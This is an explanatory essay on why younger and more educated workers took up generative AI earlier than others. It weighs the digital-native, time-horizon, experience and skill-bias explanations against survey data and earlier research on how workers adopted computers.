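# Why younger and more educated workers adopted generative AI first

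## The age and education gaps and the two main explanations

Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that produces text, images or code in response to requests. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, surveys in many countries have found that younger people use generative AI more than older people, and graduates more than people with less schooling. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that in the European Union in 2025, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. The share was 49% among people with a high level of formal education and 22% among those with little or none.

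Among the EU countries Euronews (2026) analysed, the only exception was Ireland, where people with a low level of education used the tools most. David Deming, a Harvard economist who helps run a large US survey of AI use, said in Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* that younger and more educated people lead in almost every new technology, including personal computers. That history is a reason to look for causes that are not specific to chatbots.

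The two most common explanations are that younger workers are more at ease with new technology and that generative AI favors skilled workers. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, report evidence consistent with both from a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, conducted for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. The share who had used generative AI for work in the past week was highest among workers in their 20s and 30s and fell with age after that. Suh and Oh call this "consistent with the 'digital native' hypothesis", meaning that younger cohorts learn new interfaces more easily. Workers with a four-year degree were also much more likely to have used it than those with high school or less, which Suh and Oh take to fit the idea that generative AI is skill-biased, at least "in the early adoption phase". Violante's *Skill-Biased Technical Change* defines skill-biased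 technical change as a shift in technology that raises the productivity of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, and therefore the relative demand for them.

Suh and Oh offer both remarks as interpretations. Each accompanies a chart of use by group, which doesn't measure how hard workers found the tool to learn. Their later regressions show that both gaps remain among workers in similar jobs. This narrows the possible explanations somewhat, but the regressions don't measure difficulty of learning either.

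### Adoption, exposure and controls

Adoption means using generative AI at all, but surveys measure it differently. In Suh and Oh's sample of Korean workers, 63.5% had ever used generative AI in any setting, 51.8% had ever used it for work, and 37.4% had used it for work in the past week. Any of these figures could be reported as the Korean adoption rate. Suh and Oh also measured intensity, the daily time that users spend with generative AI. In the United States, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers whether they use generative AI for their job, with no time window, and 45% said yes in May 2026. Other surveys measure adoption by firms. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, reviewed the surveys then available and found rates from 5% to about 40% among firms and from 20% to 40% among workers.

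How a survey defines use can change the size of a gap as well as the level of use. If many older workers try a chatbot once and then stop, the age gap will be smaller when the survey counts anyone who has ever used one than when it counts only those who used one in the last week.

Researchers usually state these gaps in percentage points. In Eurostat's figures, the gap is 57 points between the youngest and oldest groups and 27 between the most and least educated. The OECD (2026) reports gaps of 53.6 points by age and about 21 by education across its member countries. A gap in points must be small when almost nobody or almost everybody uses a technology. If 2% of one group and 1% of another use a tool, the gap is one point, even though the first group's share is twice as large.

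Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could speed up, whether or not anyone has adopted it. The most influential scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023). It counts a task as directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, which would at least double a worker's hourly output on that task. A second category covers tasks that would need extra software built on the chatbot to reach the same saving. All other tasks count as unexposed. By this measure, 19% of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026).

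An exposure score is assigned to a task or occupation, so it is the same for a 25-year-old receptionist and a 60-year-old one. It also leaves much of actual use unexplained. Based on exposure alone, Bick and colleagues predicted that 54% of US receptionists and information clerks would use generative AI at work, but 7.6% did. Among construction equipment operators, 61% used it, compared with a predicted 20%.

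Controlling for occupation means comparing people only with others in the same occupation, such as accountants with accountants, and then averaging the differences. A regression does this by giving each occupation its own baseline rate of use. The remaining age gap is the part that does not come from younger and older people holding different jobs. Drawing on earlier studies, *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) describes younger, more educated and male workers as consistently more likely to use generative AI than others in the same occupation.

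Controlling for occupation has two weaknesses. Jobs with the same title can differ a great deal, so some differences in work remain after the controls. Education also often determines which occupation people enter, so the controlled education gap leaves out one of the main ways a degree leads to AI use. The controlled gap is closer to the difference we would see between two people with different schooling in the same job, so the uncontrolled gap is the right figure for describing who uses AI.

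### The adoption rule

Bick and colleagues propose a simple rule for the decision itself. A worker uses generative AI for a task when the productivity gain exceeds the cost of using it. With *g* for the gain, *c* for the cost, *i* for the worker and *t* for the task, the worker adopts if

g(t) > c(i,t), where c(i,t) = m(t) + p(i) + e(i,t).

The first part of the cost, *m*, is common to everyone who does the task. It is high for work with confidential data, which managers do not want in a chatbot, and for work that needs much trial and error before the tool becomes useful. The second part, *p*, differs between people but is the same across all of a person's tasks. It reflects their skills, beliefs, preferences and earlier experience with the tools, and Bick and colleagues later let it fall as experience builds up. The third part, *e*, is chance variation. For example, one worker may find AI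 easy to use for coding and awkward for brainstorming, while a colleague finds the reverse. The adoption rate for a task is the share of workers whose cost is below the gain, so a larger gain brings in people whose costs were just above the old gain.

In this version the gain has no *i*, so everyone who does a task would gain the same amount from using AI. If two people do the same task and only one uses AI, their costs must differ. This simplification is harmless for Bick and colleagues, who wanted to connect exposure scores with observed use. But applied to the education gap, it would rule out the possibility that graduates use AI more for the same task because they gain more from it. The gain therefore has to vary between workers too, as g(i,t).

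*The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker with a fixed budget of time who can spend some of it supervising an AI tool. In this model, adoption depends on the match between the worker and the job. The worker adopts the tool only if it does its mix of tasks faster than the worker could and the worker needs more of that mix in their job. For example, if two lawyers have the same title but one is slow at research and the other is slow with clients, a research tool may be worth the first lawyer's time but not the second's.

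*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using survey data from Germany. Its index weighs AI's productivity against the cost of using it, and the worker's productivity against their wage. The index accounts for almost 60% of the differences in adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. Because the index works at the level of occupations and the paper infers user costs from adoption itself, the result supports the general rule more than it supports any claim about age or schooling.

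In the digital-native explanation, younger workers have a lower *p*. In the simplest form of the skill-bias explanation, more educated workers have a higher *g*. The rule also allows a third explanation, in which people of different ages and schooling could have the same *p* and the same *g* for any given task but do different tasks. Surveys of whole populations include an extreme case of this, because they cover students and retired people as well as workers. Across the OECD, three-quarters of students aged 16 and over use generative AI, compared with 41.1% of employed people and 12.5% of retired and otherwise inactive people. Many Europeans aged 16 to 24 are students and many aged 65 to 74 are pensioners, so some of Eurostat's 57-point gap must come from students having essays to write and pensioners having no job, rather than from how easily they use new interfaces.

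It is less clear which of the two explanations fits education than which fits age. Violante describes several versions of the idea that technology and skill go together, including one about learning that goes back to Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps in 1966. In that version, educated workers acquire the knowledge a new technology requires more easily, so they benefit during the transition, and their advantage fades as others catch up. Suh and Oh's phrase "in the early adoption phase" fits this version at least as well as the one about larger gains. Henseke interprets education similarly. Workers have to learn to write prompts, judge the output and fit the tool into their routines, and those with more schooling may find this easier. If so, education works through *p*, as youth is supposed to, and the two explanations describe the same cause in two groups.

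### One gap from three causes

A gap in use is weak evidence of its source, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50% of group A and 30% of group B use generative AI, a gap of 20 points. Suppose also that we measure the benefit and burden of using it in minutes per week, and that the burden is spread evenly over a range, so some workers find the tool easy and others find it hard.

| Source of the gap | Group A: 50% use AI | Group B: 30% use AI |
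|---|---|---|
| Lower personal costs in A | Gain 50, costs from 0 to 100 | Gain 50, costs from 20 to 120 |
| Larger gains in A | Gain 70, costs from 20 to 120 | Gain 50, costs from 20 to 120 |
| Different jobs | 80% in office jobs, 20% in manual jobs | 40% in office jobs, 60% in manual jobs |

In the first row, adopting AI takes less than 50 minutes for half of group A but only 30% of group B. In the second row, adoption times are the same in both groups, but AI saves group A 20 minutes more, so 50% of group A again uses it. In the third row, adoption times range from 20 to 120 minutes in both groups, and AI saves 80 minutes in an office job and 30 in a manual one. In both groups, 60% of office workers and 10% of manual workers therefore use AI, and group A's overall share is higher only because it has twice as many office workers.

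Controlling for occupation would identify the third case, because the gap would disappear when office workers are compared with each other, but it would not separate the first two. The decision to use AI depends only on the difference between the time it saves and the time it requires, so cutting the time required by 20 minutes for everyone has the same effect on use as raising the time saved by 20 minutes. More respondents or finer occupational categories would not help, because telling the two cases apart requires separate evidence on the time required or the time saved.

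The time users save looks like such evidence. In the invented case, users in group A save 20 minutes more than users in group B if the cause is larger gains, but no more if it is lower costs. Among the Korean users, Suh and Oh found no clear difference in time saved between university graduates and workers who stopped at high school. Their June 2026 follow-up with Jongwon Yoon found especially large savings among lower-skilled workers, according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*. Both findings fit poorly with the idea that graduates adopt because they gain more.

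They do not refute it, though, because users are a self-selected group. Suppose half the workers at every level of education would save 40 minutes a week by using AI and the other half would save 80. If using it requires 30 minutes of a graduate's time, all graduates use it and save 60 minutes on average. If it requires 60 minutes of a less educated worker's time, only those who would save 80 use it. Less educated users then report larger savings, even though the possible savings are the same in both groups. Even if every graduate saved ten minutes more, the graduates' average would be 70, still below 80.

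Something similar happened with hybrid maize in Kenya. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, followed farming households from 1996 to 2004 and estimated what each would gain from planting hybrid seed. A small group had the highest estimated returns, about 150%, but did not plant it because they lived far from seed and fertilizer distributors, and the cost of getting supplies offset the benefit. A larger group with lower returns planted hybrid every season. Ranking the farmers' gains by their use of the seed would therefore have put those with the highest returns near the bottom. Suri could estimate the gains because the data included harvests as well as seed use, and because at least 30% of households switched into or out of hybrid from one period to the next, so Suri could observe the same farm with and without it.

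## Why younger workers might adopt first

Younger workers might take up generative AI first for at least four reasons. They grew up with more digital technology, they have more working years in which to benefit from what they learn, they have less invested in older methods, and more of them are beginners, who may gain the most from AI's help. Only the first reason is specific to their generation. A 25-year-old in 1980 also had a long career ahead and little experience, but had not grown up with computers.

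### Growing up with digital technology

The best-known statement of the digital-native account is Prensky's (2001) essay about American schools, *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*. Prensky argued that the students of the time were the first to have spent their whole lives with computers, video games and mobile phones, and that they therefore "think and process information fundamentally differently". He compared digital technology to a language. People who grow up with it are native speakers, and people who learn it later are immigrants who always keep something of an accent. His examples of the accent include printing out emails and reading a program's manual instead of expecting the program to teach them how to use it.

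The digital natives explanation is a claim about birth cohort. Prensky compares people who came to digital technology later to immigrants who never quite lose their accent, and nothing in the comparison suggests that natives lose their fluency as they age. *The 'digital natives' debate* (Bennett, Maton and Kervin, 2008) gives the generation's birth years as roughly 1980 to 1994, so its oldest members turned 46 in 2026. If upbringing explains who uses generative AI, workers in their early 40s should resemble 30-year-olds more than 55-year-olds, and the dividing age should rise by a year every year. Suh and Oh's Korean figures fit this only loosely, because use fell with age after the 30s even though about half of the workers in their 40s were young enough to count as natives. A looser version of the claim, in which each cohort has had a little more exposure than the one before, would produce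 a steady decline with age like the Korean one, but it is much harder to distinguish from an effect of age itself.

Bennett and colleagues reviewed the research on young people's skills and found that Prensky had relied on anecdotes and appeals to common sense. In a 2004 survey of 4,374 students at 13 US institutions, nearly all used word processing and email, but only about 21% made their own content for the web. Two surveys of Australian university students found that 21% kept a blog, 24% used social networks and 21.5% downloaded podcasts, all fairly new at the time. Bennett and colleagues concluded that there may be as much variation within the generation as between generations. Two years later, in *Beyond the ‘digital natives’ debate* (2010), Bennett and Maton wrote that newer research had also shown flaws in the idea of a single tech-savvy generation.

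The criticism is convincing against Prensky's claim that a whole generation has the same skills. It is weaker against the narrower claim that matters for adoption, that younger people find new tools somewhat easier on average. Young people's skills can vary widely and still be higher on average than older people's. The student surveys also had no older comparison group, so they can't show whether there was an average difference or how large it was.

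Another reason for doubt comes from one of Prensky's own stories, in which young engineers balked at an unfamiliar interface. A group of professors had written design software for mechanical engineers and met strong resistance, largely because users had to master hundreds of new buttons and options. The users of such software were almost all men between 20 and 30. Prensky's company got them interested by turning the training into a shooting game. He told the story to show that young people need a different style of teaching.

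### Time to recoup the cost of learning

A worker learns a tool once and benefits for as long as they keep using it. Someone close to retirement has less time to benefit, and so less reason to learn it. This would produce an age gap in adoption even if people of all ages learned equally fast.

Suppose that learning to use an AI tool well takes 20 hours and then saves two hours a week. A worker would recover the time spent learning in ten weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, a worker five years from retirement would save 460 hours for the 20 spent learning. A younger colleague with 35 years to go would save 3,220 hours, but learning the tool is worthwhile for both.

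Retirement would lead these two workers to different choices only if the numbers changed a lot. If the tool still saves two hours a week, learning it would have to take more than 460 hours, or over 11 weeks of full-time work, for the older worker to be better off without it. If learning still takes 20 hours, the tool would have to save less than about five minutes a week. Similarly, a worker who sees only a one in 30 chance that the tool will save two hours a week, and otherwise expects no savings, should skip it with five years left before retirement and try it with 35. But people can usually try a chatbot for an hour and stop if it doesn't help, so they don't have to risk the full 20 hours.

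Two further considerations shrink the younger worker's advantage. Economists value later gains less than earlier ones. In the standard formula, which Spitz (2005), in *The Effects of Changes in the Unemployment Compensation System*, applies to computer skills, the return to learning at age *a* is

R + R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … + R/(1 + r)ⁿ, where n = 65 − a.

Here *R* is the yearly net gain, *r* is the discount rate and 65 is the official retirement age. With a discount rate of 5%, the sum is about 17.4 times *R* at age 30 and 5.3 times *R* at age 60. The younger worker has seven times as many years left, but the investment is worth only about three times as much. AI tools also change quickly. If what a worker learns today is out of date in two years, everyone more than two years from retirement has the same time to benefit.

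A short horizon therefore predicts similar use across most of working life and a drop in the last few years, not the decline from the 40s onward in the Korean survey. It is a more plausible explanation when a new technology requires people to retrain for a changed job and not just to learn a program. *Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers* (Bartel and Sicherman, 1993) combined data on productivity growth and training requirements with surveys of older American men. An unexpected change in the pace of technology led the men to retire sooner, as one would expect if retraining had become a poor investment for them. *The Economics of Has-Beens* (MacDonald and Weisbach, 2004) modeled an extreme case, in which older workers don't find it worthwhile to update their skills and a few young, highly paid people can come to dominate an occupation. It suggests that architecture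 has features that make this more likely.

### Experience with older methods

Experienced workers may also have more to lose by switching. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) presents a model in which each generation of technology, or vintage, requires its own skills. In this model, people who are good at the old technology have a reason to stay with it, so use of a new one peaks only some time after it appears.

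Suppose an experienced analyst writes a report in four hours and a new colleague needs eight. With an AI tool, each needs six hours at first and three after some practice. The new colleague saves two hours on the first report, while the analyst loses two hours on each report until she improves, and eventually saves only one. The new colleague therefore has a much better reason to start, even though both learn the tool equally quickly and are equally comfortable with computers. *Experience vs. Obsolescence* (Kredler, 2014) extends Chari and Hopenhayn's model to cover the effect of such a switch on pay. In that version, wages rise as workers build up skill in a technology, come under pressure as it ages, and fall sharply when workers move to a new one.

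The example assumes that the analyst's experience is useless with the new tool. Spitz cites work by the economist Bruce Weinberg suggesting that this assumption was partly wrong for computers, because some of what people learn on the job made computers more useful to them. Something similar could easily happen with generative AI. An analyst who knows the subject can quickly see what is wrong with a draft, which might cut her time to two hours while the new colleague still takes three. Experience could then raise adoption instead of lowering it.

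Beginners might also adopt first because the tool supplies knowledge they lack. A new lawyer who doesn't know how to word a clause gets a usable draft from a chatbot, while a senior lawyer gets something she could have written herself in a few minutes. Unlike the analyst, the senior lawyer may use the chatbot well from the first day and still have little to gain. Tracking people's output after they start using the tool could help distinguish the two cases. If old skills are the obstacle, experienced workers should get slower and then recover. If the tool mainly fills gaps in knowledge, they should never get slower but should improve less than beginners. Experiments can measure this by giving both groups the same tool.

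In either case, adoption depends on experience in the job, which is only loosely related to age. A 50-year-old who has just changed careers should behave like a 25-year-old beginner.

### How older workers took up computers

The long record of computer use provides a test of these ideas. In *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, Friedberg (1999) found in several American data sets that computer use at work varied surprisingly little across most ages and was lower only among the oldest workers, as a short horizon predicts. She concluded that most people, old or young, learned to use computers when they needed to, and that the oldest used them less because they were about to retire. She reached the same conclusion in the published version (2003).

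Retirement plans are hard to use as an explanation because they may be a result of computer use as well as a cause. If some people retire early because they dislike computers, those about to retire will use computers less even if nobody has considered whether they will work long enough to benefit from learning. Friedberg's 2003 analysis suggests that using a computer led some people to delay retirement. The evidence from Germany is less clear. Schleife (2004), in *Computer Use and the Employment Status of Older Workers*, found that computer users were more likely to stay in full-time work, but the link disappeared after she accounted for differences between workers, jobs and firms.

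Spitz got around the difficulty by using changes in German law. Until the end of 1984, people of any age could draw unemployment benefit for at most 12 months. The government then extended the limit for older workers in several steps and partly reversed this in 1997. At its most generous, the system could support a worker who lost a job at 55 until a pension began, which cut the time left to benefit from new skills without changing anyone's age or ability. Spitz compared these changes with computer use in four surveys of West German employees, with about 83,000 respondents.

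| Survey | Users aged 25–35 | Users aged 58–64 | Gap in points | Ratio | Benefit limit for workers over 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.8 | 2.1 | 12 months |
| 1985/86 | 21.4% | 14.7% | 6.7 | 1.5 | 18 to 24 months |
| 1991/92 | 38.6% | 21.9% | 16.7 | 1.8 | 32 months |
| 1998/99 | 57.5% | 45.3% | 12.2 | 1.3 | 28 months |

Spitz measured how far each affected age group fell behind workers under 42, whose benefits stayed the same, holding education, sex and occupation constant. Compared with 1979, workers aged 54 to 64 had lost 2.9 points by 1985/86 and 10.1 by 1991/92, but only 7.4 by 1998/99, after the benefit cut. Because the gap grew and shrank with the benefits, Spitz concluded that incentives mattered more than ability.

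Her evidence only partly fits that conclusion. Workers aged 44 to 48 could draw benefits for ten months longer by 1991/92, but they kept pace with younger workers. Those aged 42 and 43 fell behind by 3.4 points after an extension of only six months, although they were more than 20 years from the official retirement age. Much of the table would also make sense if older workers simply started later. The gap in points would then be small while few people used computers, widest in the middle of the spread and small again at the end. The youngest group was already twice as likely to use a computer in 1979, although Spitz describes use that year as flat across ages and argues that older workers kept up even when computers required programming skills. But a delay alone should make the ratio between the groups fall steadily, and it rose between 1985/86 and 1991/92, when benefits were most generous.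 Incentives therefore probably had some effect, though a smaller one than Spitz suggests.

*Do Older Workers Have More Trouble Using a Computer Than Younger Workers?* (Borghans and ter Weel, 2002) found that age made no difference to computer use among British workers after accounting for wages and the tasks in each job. In the 1997 survey it used, computer use was highest between the ages of 30 and 44. The paper's explanation is that computers save working time, and employers have more reason to save the time of people they pay more. Wages vary with age, and this accounted for most of the age pattern.

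The full results appear in their Dutch article *Computers zijn geen probleem voor ouderen* ("Computers are no problem for older people", 2001). The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizable age gap. Workers aged 50 to 60 had about 25% lower odds of using a computer than similar workers in their 20s, but the margin of error runs from 56% lower to 29% higher.

Borghans and ter Weel found that among people who used computers at work, those in their 20s were more skilled than everyone else, even compared with people who used computers as much and had done so five years earlier. Workers over 50 were not significantly less skilled than workers in their 30s and 40s. Borghans and ter Weel suggest that the youngest group had used computers at school, when they had plenty of time to explore them. This is close to the digital-native account, except that these people were born around 1970, a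 decade before Prensky's natives. Their extra skill did not clearly increase their computer use or pay. *ICT and older workers*, a survey of the printing industry and wholesale trade, however, found that older workers used computer technology less, used simpler applications and had more difficulty with them.

The longest record comes from the United States, where Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, tracked computer and internet use in 191 occupational groups between 1984 and 2017. Older workers adopted them later than younger workers in the same occupation but eventually reached the same level of use. Among college graduates, the gap was largest in the 1980s and early 1990s and had disappeared by the mid-2010s.

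Hudomiet and Willis call the difference a "knowledge gap". They assume that computers are equally useful to everyone aged 40 or over in the same occupation, and that people under 50 always learn to use them when they are useful. If 60% of accountants in their 40s use a computer and 45% of older accountants do, the knowledge gap is 15 percentage points. But that gap could also come from older accountants who were able to learn but decided it wasn't worth the effort so close to retirement. Some of the gap's later disappearance must have come from younger users growing older rather than from older workers catching up. Workers aged 50 to 69 in 2017 were between 15 and 34 when IBM's personal computer appeared in the early 1980s, so many of them had used computers for most of their careers.

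### Tools that work in ordinary language

Generative AI should be easier for older people to start using than personal computers were. Hudomiet and Willis point out that many men born in the 1930s had to learn to type before they could make much use of one. A chatbot has few menus or commands to learn, and people can ask it for things in the language they already speak. If younger workers were ahead mainly because they were used to interfaces, their lead should be smaller with chatbots than it was with earlier software.

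However easy the tool is to operate, people still have to learn the other skills that Henseke lists, such as judging the output. This usual reply is a good reason to expect learning to take effort, but a poor reason to expect it to take younger people less effort. Checking an answer takes knowledge of the subject, which experienced workers are more likely to have. Growing up online doesn't seem to teach people to judge information either. Bennett and colleagues describe one study in which middle-school students searching the web often made "hasty, random choices".

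Habit may be a better explanation than skill. Prensky's examples of a digital immigrant's "accent" include turning to the internet for information second rather than first. A 55-year-old might find a chatbot easy to use and still not think to open it. If habit is the reason, a reminder or a short demonstration should close much of the age gap, whereas older workers who find chatbots harder to learn would need training.

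### What each explanation predicts

In a single survey, a person's age also fixes their birth year, so we need surveys from several years to separate the effects of upbringing from those of age. Comparing people of the same age with different amounts of experience helps to separate the other explanations. The table shows what we should see if only one explanation were true.

| Explanation | By birth year | By age | By experience at a given age | Over time |
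|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital upbringing | Higher use among people born after about 1980 | A drop at about 46 in 2026 | No difference | The drop moves up by one year of age each year |
| Time to recoup | No separate effect | Similar use until the last years before retirement | No difference | The drop stays close to retirement age and shrinks if learning gets easier |
| Skills in older methods | No separate effect | Lower use at ages when most people have long experience | Lower use among experienced workers | The gap closes as experienced workers learn the tool or retire |
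| Larger gains for beginners | No separate effect | Higher use at ages when many people are new to their jobs | Higher use among beginners, including older career changers | The gap lasts, because new beginners keep arriving |

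## Why more educated workers might adopt first

Economists use the term "skill-biased" in two ways when they write about AI. *Low barriers, high stakes*, by Arntz, Baum and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany, which found that 64% used AI tools, though only 20% used them frequently. The paper calls this spread "strongly skill-biased", meaning that more skilled workers are more likely to use the tools. In research on wages, the term means, as Violante defines it, a rise in the relative demand for skilled workers, whoever uses the technology.

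A gap in use doesn't show that demand has shifted in this way, because graduates may find new methods easier to learn and judge, or may hold more of the jobs where AI is useful.

### Skill bias as a shift in demand

The wage researchers' definition owes much to work on the college premium, the amount by which American graduates out-earn people who stopped at high school. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, divided the workforce into college and high school workers and related their pay to their numbers:

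log(w₁/w₂) = (1/σ)[D − log(x₁/x₂)]

Here *w₁* and *w₂* are the wages of college and high school workers, and *x₁* and *x₂* are the amounts of labor each group supplies. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. *D* is the relative demand for college workers.

A technology is biased toward skilled workers if it raises *D*. Employers then pay college workers relatively more, unless the relative supply of those workers also rises. Katz and Murphy estimated *σ* at about 1.41, so a 10% rise in *D* increases college workers' relative pay by about 7%, and a 10% rise in their relative supply reduces it by the same amount. Between 1963 and 1987, their relative supply grew by about 4.5% a year, while their relative pay rose and fell with almost no overall trend. Relative demand must therefore have grown by about 4.5% a year.

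Katz and Murphy inferred *D* from wages and supply, so it includes the effects of trade, changes in what consumers buy, and technology. The growth of industries and occupations that employ many graduates accounted for about a third of the shift in demand. Most of the rest took place within detailed sectors, and Katz and Murphy thought that new technology was the likely reason.

If AI makes graduates more productive relative to other workers, their relative pay rises by less than their relative productivity. In the standard production function behind the equation, the change in *D* equals (*σ* − 1) times the change in graduates' relative productivity. With *σ* at 1.41, a 10% relative gain in productivity would raise *D* by about 4% and graduates' relative pay by about 3%. If *σ* were below 1, the same gain would lower their relative pay, because the extra graduate work would be worth little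 without more labor from other workers.

The equation has no term for who operates the technology. If workers without degrees operate a warehouse robot that replaces many other workers without degrees, *D* rises even though no graduate operates the robot.

### Higher use with smaller gains

Graduates can lead in using a technology and still gain less from it than other workers. If 40% of graduates use AI and it raises each user's output by 5%, the average gain across all graduates is 2%. If only 20% of other workers use it but each user produces 15% more, the average gain across those workers is 3%. With Katz and Murphy's estimate of *σ*, graduates' relative pay would fall by about 0.3%, although they are twice as likely to use AI. At these gains per user, 60% of graduates would have to use AI for the two averages to be equal.

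Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, found a similar split in a model of the whole labor market. In their model, AI can help workers with a task, take the task over, or simplify it so it requires less skill. Lower-skill workers face the highest adoption costs, yet AI narrows wage inequality whether it progresses slowly or rapidly, mainly because simplification lets these workers compete for jobs they previously lacked the skills to do. Adoption costs reduce this effect but don't cancel it.

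Simplification might matter less than the model implies. If AI drafts and people check, the remaining work may require more skill than before. The economist Alex Imas argues in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that AI tends to narrow skill differences when experimenters give everyone the same tool and tasks, but that when people choose for themselves, those who already have the judgment to use AI well have an advantage.

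### Learning and judging new methods

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) observed that American farmers with more education adopted productive innovations earlier. They thought these farmers could better understand information from farm journals, seed companies and the Department of Agriculture, and so could tell promising ideas from poor ones. They considered it "prudent" for a farmer who got less out of a technical journal to wait until better-educated friends had succeeded with the new method.

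They turned this into a model of how quickly practice catches up with knowledge:

dA/dt = Φ(h)(T − A)

*T* is the level of the best technology available, *A* is the level in use, and *h* is education. Φ(h) is the share of the gap between *T* and *A* that people close each year, and it rises with education. If *T* grows at a steady rate *λ*, the gap, as a proportion of *A*, eventually settles at *λ*/Φ(h).

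Nelson and Phelps modeled whole economies, but the same arithmetic applies to two groups of workers. If the best available technology improves by 4% a year and one group closes 10% of the gap each year, the technology stays 40% ahead of what that group uses. If a more educated group closes 20% of its gap each year, the technology stays 20% ahead of what it uses. If the technology stops improving, both groups eventually catch up and education no longer makes a difference.

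This suggests that the education gap in adopting generative AI could close, since nearly everyone may eventually use a chatbot. But as long as the tools keep changing, more educated workers could stay ahead in using the newest features. *The Role of Education in Technology Use and Adoption* (Riddell and Song, 2012) summarizes Gregory Wozniak's research on farmers in the 1980s, which fits the idea of a temporary lead. Farm operators with more education were more likely to adopt an innovation early, but education made no difference to its use several periods after it appeared.

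Judging a new method is a different skill from learning to use it. A farmer who waits to adopt a new seed may have no trouble planting it once he has decided that it works. Judging in advance should matter less with chatbots because they are easy to try. And if graduates are better at telling good uses from bad ones, they should use AI more for the tasks it does well and avoid it for those it does badly, so their overall use wouldn't necessarily be higher.

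Theodore Schultz and other economists extended the argument to economic change in general. Riddell and Song cite his 1964 and 1975 work among studies that argue educated people have an advantage in dealing with such change. But most of the evidence was a correlation between schooling and adoption, and Nelson and Phelps themselves noted that some farmers may have been both educated and quick to innovate because they came from prosperous, progressive families.

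Riddell and Song separated the effect of schooling from that of ability and ambition by using changes in Canadian school attendance laws. At different times, provinces changed the ages at which children had to start school and could leave it. People born in different years in the same province therefore had to spend different amounts of time in school, regardless of their ability or ambition. In a sample of 101,612 from surveys between 1999 and 2005, an extra year of school raised the chance of using a computer at work by 7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points in an ordinary regression. Both estimates compare workers in the same broad industries and occupations. An extra year of school also added 1.2 years of experience with computers at work, so people with more schooling had started using them earlier.

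This is good evidence that schooling affects the use of some technologies, but weak evidence about the effect of university degrees. The laws affected teenagers who would otherwise have left school, most of whom were not choosing between a job and a university. The gaps in AI use between graduates and everyone else involve a later stage of education, which may have a different effect.

The Canadian results also leave open why schooling matters. Riddell and Song found that schooling had no clear effect on the use of computer-controlled equipment, such as industrial robots and retail scanners, or of other devices such as cash registers. If school made people better at learning any new tool, it should have increased the use of these machines too, unless they were so easy to learn that schooling made no difference or employers assigned the machines to certain jobs. Riddell and Song concluded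 that schooling increases the use of technologies that help people do more demanding work, but not of those that make work more routine. That conclusion fits the idea that educated workers gain more from new technologies at least as well as the idea that they learn them more easily.

If schooling and a digital upbringing both lead people to adopt AI sooner by making new tools easier to learn, a course in using AI should narrow both the age gap and the education gap. But the education gap would remain, even after everyone had learned to use AI equally well, if graduates gain more from using it.

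### Graduates in desk jobs

Graduates may also use AI more because they end up in different kinds of jobs, a process economists call sorting. A chatbot can help write a report or a computer program but is of little use for laying bricks. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers with higher wages* finds that exposure is greater among more educated Americans in well-paid jobs.

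Computer use at work was also more common among more educated workers. In 1989, 58% of American college graduates used a computer at work, compared with 29% of high school graduates, according to Krueger's 1991 working paper, *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*. The gap between job types was even larger in relative terms, with 48% of white-collar workers and 12% of blue-collar workers using one. But about 39% of workers aged 40 to 54 used a computer, compared with 29% of those aged 18 to 24. An education gap can therefore appear without younger workers adopting first, as one would expect if computers went to people in established office jobs.

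### The dispute over computers and pay

Researchers in the 1990s also asked whether computers made their users more valuable to employers or just went to people who already had good jobs. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimated that American workers who used computers on the job earned 10 to 15% more than similar workers who didn't. In his working paper, the estimate for 1989 shrank as he controlled for more differences between workers. Computer users earned 38.4% more than non-users before any controls, 20.6% more after controlling for education, experience and other characteristics, 13.9% more after adding 44 occupational groups, and 11.4% more after adding 48 industries.

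Krueger concluded that the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education in the 1980s. The gap in computer use between college and high school graduates grew from 22 percentage points in 1984 to 29 in 1989. In estimates that control for broad occupation, workers who used computers earned about 15% more than those who didn't in 1984, and 18% more in 1989. Multiplying the usage gap by the pay gap suggests that computers added roughly 3% to college graduates' relative pay in 1984 and 5% in 1989. This calculation is valid only if using a computer actually raised people's pay.

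DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested this with three large German surveys. They found a wage premium for computer use much like the American one, but they also found that workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, or who sat down at work, earned considerably more. Almost everyone can use a pencil, so the pencil premium must have come from the kinds of people who used pencils at work and the kinds of jobs they held, and the computer premium could have had the same source.

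In *Computers and the Wage Structure*, Michael Handel also questioned whether the wage premium for using a computer was a return to skill. Krueger had estimated that using a computer was worth about as much in wages as two years of schooling. If the premium paid for a skill, the average user would have needed the equivalent of two years' training to acquire it, which Handel thought unlikely.

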